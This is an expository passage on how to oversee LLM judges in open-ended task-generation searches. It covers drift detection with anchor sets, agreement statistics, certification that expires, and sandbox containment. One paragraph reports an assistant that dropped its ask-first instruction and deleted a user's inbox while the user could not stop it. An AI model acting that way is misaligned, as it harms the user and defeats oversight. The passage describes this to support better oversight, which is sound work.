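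A small number of trusted labels can help developers oversee a judge if they keep checking that its scores still relate to those labels in the same way. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a few such labels to learn how to translate a judge's scores into the ratings that a more trusted source would give. For each new context, they collect a few more labels and test whether the translation is still right on average. If it isn't, developers must redo the translation or decline to report a figure. On 4,961 chatbot prompts, the translation held for three of the four other configurations tested but failed for one that was deliberately unhelpful, and the check detected the failure. The trusted ratings came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an expensive model's ratings but doesn't test whether it can recover a person's. In an open-ended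 search, each new stretch of tasks would count as a new context.

Developers need a measure of progress that does not depend on the model's approval, because a score that does, such as ANNECS-OMNI, can rise while people lose interest. They could test the agents on tasks that people wrote before the run, or have people rate a sample of what the system produces.

Approval works best when the system can't influence it. In the recommendation system, a person must approve each new set of instructions for the judge, and the developers keep the old set in case they need to restore it. When a system proposes changes to its own evaluator, Gong and colleagues also require that the power to approve stay with someone the change could not replace. The approver still needs evidence about what the change will do.

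### Did the tasks change or the judge?

If an overseer sees a judge start to reject more tasks, the generator may be producing fewer interesting ones, or the judge may have become stricter. Companies that use a model to monitor a product have the same problem when the average score falls. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a way to tell the two explanations apart using an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already rated.

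The developers choose the anchors before monitoring starts and use them for nothing else. The original judge scores them all, and the developers record the average gap between its scores and the human ones. All scores run from 0 to 1, and Li rescales the gap to the same range:

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the people agree. The baseline, which is the average gap at the start, can be higher or lower than 0.5 because the method tracks changes in the judge's errors rather than the errors themselves.

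During monitoring, the program regularly picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. It then places an imaginary bet that the judge has changed. The program starts with a wealth of 1, and to detect a stricter judge it updates that wealth after every anchor:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (baseline − gap))

A second bet, with the sign reversed, detects a more lenient judge. The size of each bet can depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the bets are fair and the wealth has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Because there are two bets, an alarm set at 20 has at most a 10% chance of ever going off by mistake, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone checks. With several rating scales, the alarm level must rise in proportion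 to their number to keep that 10% limit.

Suppose the gap on every anchor is 0.5 and the judge then becomes stricter by 0.1. Each gap falls to 0.45. With a bet of 1, the wealth grows by 5% per anchor and passes 20 at the 62nd anchor. Real gaps vary between anchors, which slows the growth.

Meanwhile, a similar process monitors the judge's scores on new output. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the new-output alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the new-output alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the product. A change in product quality can't set off the anchor alarm, because the anchor items and their human ratings stay the same. When both alarms go off close together, the method attributes the change only to the judge, because the new-output alarm relies on scores that the changed judge produced.

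Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through, to imitate a silent update. With 200 anchors and a new anchor score after every fifth item, the method detected the switch in all 60 streams of answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many checks, it detected the switch in only 4 of the 60 streams of answers and 4 of the 60 streams of summaries.

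In another test, a new prompt made the judge stricter. With the widest window for late anchor alarms, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm about 3% of the time. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, which is common practice, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams of answers.

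The method assumes that the human ratings remain correct. If people's standards change, an alarm still shows that the judge has moved relative to the old ratings, but those ratings may be out of date. The method also pools all the anchors, so it has less power to detect a judge whose ratings have changed only for one kind of item, such as bridges. Because it tracks the average gap, changes in opposite directions cancel out.

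### When the changes cancel out

Suppose an open-ended system has 200 anchor tasks and its developers replace the judge. The old and new judges each call 80 of the tasks interesting, but each judge's list includes 30 tasks that the other's does not.

| | New judge: interesting | New judge: boring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge: interesting | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Old judge: boring | 30 | 90 | 120 |
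| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The acceptance rate is 40% for both judges, so an overseer who watches only that rate sees no change. Yet the judges agree on just 140 of the 200 tasks, or 70%, and luck accounts for much of that. Two judges that each accepted 40% of tasks at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Cohen's kappa shows how far the agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance:

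kappa = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

Li's method would not detect this change. The new judge labels things "interesting" exactly as often as the old one, so both have the same average gap from the human labels, whatever those labels are. Similarly, in Li's data, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash moved the average correctness rating by less than 0.01, but the two models gave the same rating to only 70% of the answers.

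Developers have to compare verdicts task by task to find such changes. They should also run the old judge twice on the anchors, because some of the 60 flips may be chance. The human labels can then show whether the update helped. On each flipped task, exactly one judge matches the label. If the new judge matches on 45 of the 60, it has 30 more matches than the old judge, and most of the flips are corrections. If the matches split evenly, the new judge is no closer to people's judgments than the old one, but the update will still take the search in a different direction.

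Flips in real comparisons can be much more lopsided. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model each gave 9,874 pass-or-fail verdicts on the same checklist items. They disagreed on 715, and in 648 of those cases Qwen passed what DeepSeek failed. The pass rate was 82% with DeepSeek as the judge and 88% with Qwen, so comparing averages could have revealed the difference. It couldn't have shown which judge was right, because this comparison included no human verdicts.

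### Comparing rankings

A simpler check has both judges rank the same fixed set of tasks. It requires neither human labels nor bets, but the judges have to give scores or compare tasks in pairs, since yes-or-no verdicts leave most tasks tied. Kendall's tau measures how similar the two rankings are:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the old judge ranks a moving bridge above dodgeball and dodgeball above waiting on tables, and the new judge swaps only the bridge and dodgeball. Two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is 1/3. The check would catch many of the flips in the 200-task example, but it misses a judge that has become equally stricter about everything. Li's method detects that change well, so it makes sense to use both.

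Judges sometimes rank models similarly even when they often disagree on single verdicts. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models anticipate what a user needs, kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.35 to 0.46, about the same as in the 200-task example. The judges' rankings of the tested models were much closer, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.89. Each model's rank depended on many verdicts, so individual disagreements partly averaged out. This averaging doesn't happen in OMNI-EPIC, because a single verdict decides whether a task is kept.

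Other rankings fared worse. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tau between different judges' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 on one benchmark. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had voted. Tau between a judge's ranking of the chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. They also tested the common practice of confirming a result with a judge from another company, which improved accuracy somewhat, mostly because it filtered out one poor judge. The judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same pairs, although noisy votes could explain part of that. A second model is therefore a weak substitute for human labels.

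*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) turns these comparisons into a rule for developers to apply before a new judge scores anything that matters. If the new judge scores the anchors higher or lower but keeps their order, they can adjust its scores. If it changes the order, rescaling cannot restore the old one, so they have to re-score the old items. If it can no longer tell the anchors apart, they should not use it. In the 200-task example, the order has changed, so the developers would re-score the archive.

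### When the search leaves the anchors behind

Anchors consist of tasks that people already know, and an open-ended search is supposed to leave those behind. Sheth and colleagues write the novelty condition from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness in symbols:

for all t < t′ there is a t″ > t′ such that E[L(M(t), A(t′))] < E[L(M(t), A(t″))]

A(t′) is the task, or other product, that the system creates at time t′. M(t) is the observer's understanding at time t, L is the observer's prediction error, and E is the average over chance. Suppose people choose the anchors after task 100, and task 200 surprises them a little. The condition requires that some later task, perhaps task 900, be even harder to predict from what they knew at task 100. The same must hold for any other task after task 100 that takes the place of task 200.

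A search that meets this condition will therefore outgrow any fixed anchor set. The formula describes prediction, not the judge's accuracy. A judge might stay accurate on tasks that nobody predicted, but the anchors couldn't show it. There is some evidence that good results on familiar material don't carry over. *Reliability without Validity* measured how often judges changed their choice when two answers swapped places. Most of the 16 judges switched more often on a harder benchmark, and for three the rate rose at least 2.4-fold. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved, so stronger models may not share the weakness.

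Approval for safety also has a limited life. Sheth and colleagues define the estimated risk of a product as its expected harm, h, given what the observer knows:

R(t, A(t′)) = E[h(A(t′)) | M(t)]

A product is acceptable if this risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails over time if:

there are t < t′ < t″ such that R(t, A(t′)) ≤ ε and R(t, A(t″)) > ε

If the threshold is 0.01 and the estimated risk is 0.002 for task 200 and 0.03 for task 900, the overseer is right to approve task 200, but that approval provides no information about task 900. Both estimates use M(t), so this overseer could in principle have foreseen the danger. The formula doesn't cover a worse case, in which task 900 also looks safe given what people know at task 100 and only later knowledge reveals the harm.

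An approval should therefore expire, for instance after a set number of tasks, and people should then label new anchors. The other half of the definition, learnability, makes this less hopeless than it sounds:

for all t < t′ < t″, E[L(M(t), A(t″))] > E[L(M(t′), A(t″))]

Observers predict a search's later products better when they have studied more of its history, so people who keep up with the search have some chance of understanding what they are labelling. Replacing every anchor at once would make old and new judges hard to compare, so Gong and colleagues recommend keeping earlier anchors and re-scoring some of the same material whenever the judge changes.

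New anchors don't help with tasks on which people have no settled view. Strong disagreement among raters would reveal these tasks. If developers let the judge decide whether they are interesting, they should record the resulting direction as their own choice.

Automatic measures of drift have a related weakness. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) stops a self-improving model when an index of changes in its output passes 0.44. The index combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern. It may suit the paper's test problems in programming and mathematics, where the right answers stay the same. In an open-ended search, however, the meaning of the output is supposed to change, so the index could pass 0.44 because the search is working.

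Gong and colleagues list evaluating safety under a changing judge as an open problem. Tests that adapt to the system can find failures that fixed tests miss, but nobody knows how many failures exist. If testers find 12 failures, the total could be 15 or 1,500. The survey also leaves open how independent the generator, the acting system and the judge must be before anyone can rely on a claim that the system is safe.

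### Does the simulator matter more than the criterion?

The criterion arguably matters little if the system can't do much. The robots that Faldor and colleagues trained exist only in the PyBullet simulator, so if GPT-4o approves a worthless task, it wastes about an hour of computing. Limits on action also keep working when the criterion drifts, and people can enforce them without understanding the criterion. Sheth and colleagues recommend isolated environments and limits on real-world action while oversight methods mature. They would allow freer exploration in art and games than in science or robotics.

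The sceptic is largely right about the published version of OMNI-EPIC. A badly chosen bridge task harms nobody, and even a perfect judge would not protect anyone if the program around it could do damage. But the limits must be outside the model's control. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw assistant that was told to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the program discarded that instruction, and the assistant began deleting the inbox while the user could not stop it remotely. A mail program that required the user's confirmation before deleting anything would have prevented this. PyBullet is only part of such a barrier, because it limits what the robot can do but not what else the model's Python code might do on the computer that runs it.

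The products of a search may also leave the simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to come from agents that learn in simulation and then fail in the real world. They suggest training agents in a rough simulator and testing them in a more accurate one, which would expose some of these failures cheaply. Other products can affect the world without a robot. Running a system on an isolated computer can stop it from carrying out a dangerous experiment, but can't contain its description of that experiment once people have read it.

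Tight limits can also hold back discovery. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society where scientists study and share whatever they like with one where a central agency controls what they study and share. Scientists may discover new weapons in the free society, but they may discover very little under central control. Faldor and colleagues want to free OMNI-EPIC from its single simulator because of a similar worry.

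Limits on what the system can do also can't make its results worth having. A contained search can spend years on tasks that no one cares about, and only a check on the criterion would reveal this. For preventing harm, the simulator matters more than that check as long as the simulator stays closed and its products stay inside. If developers open it, the judge's approval becomes one of the few remaining checks on what the system builds. That is also when the tasks are likely to change most and the old anchors are likely to cover them least.
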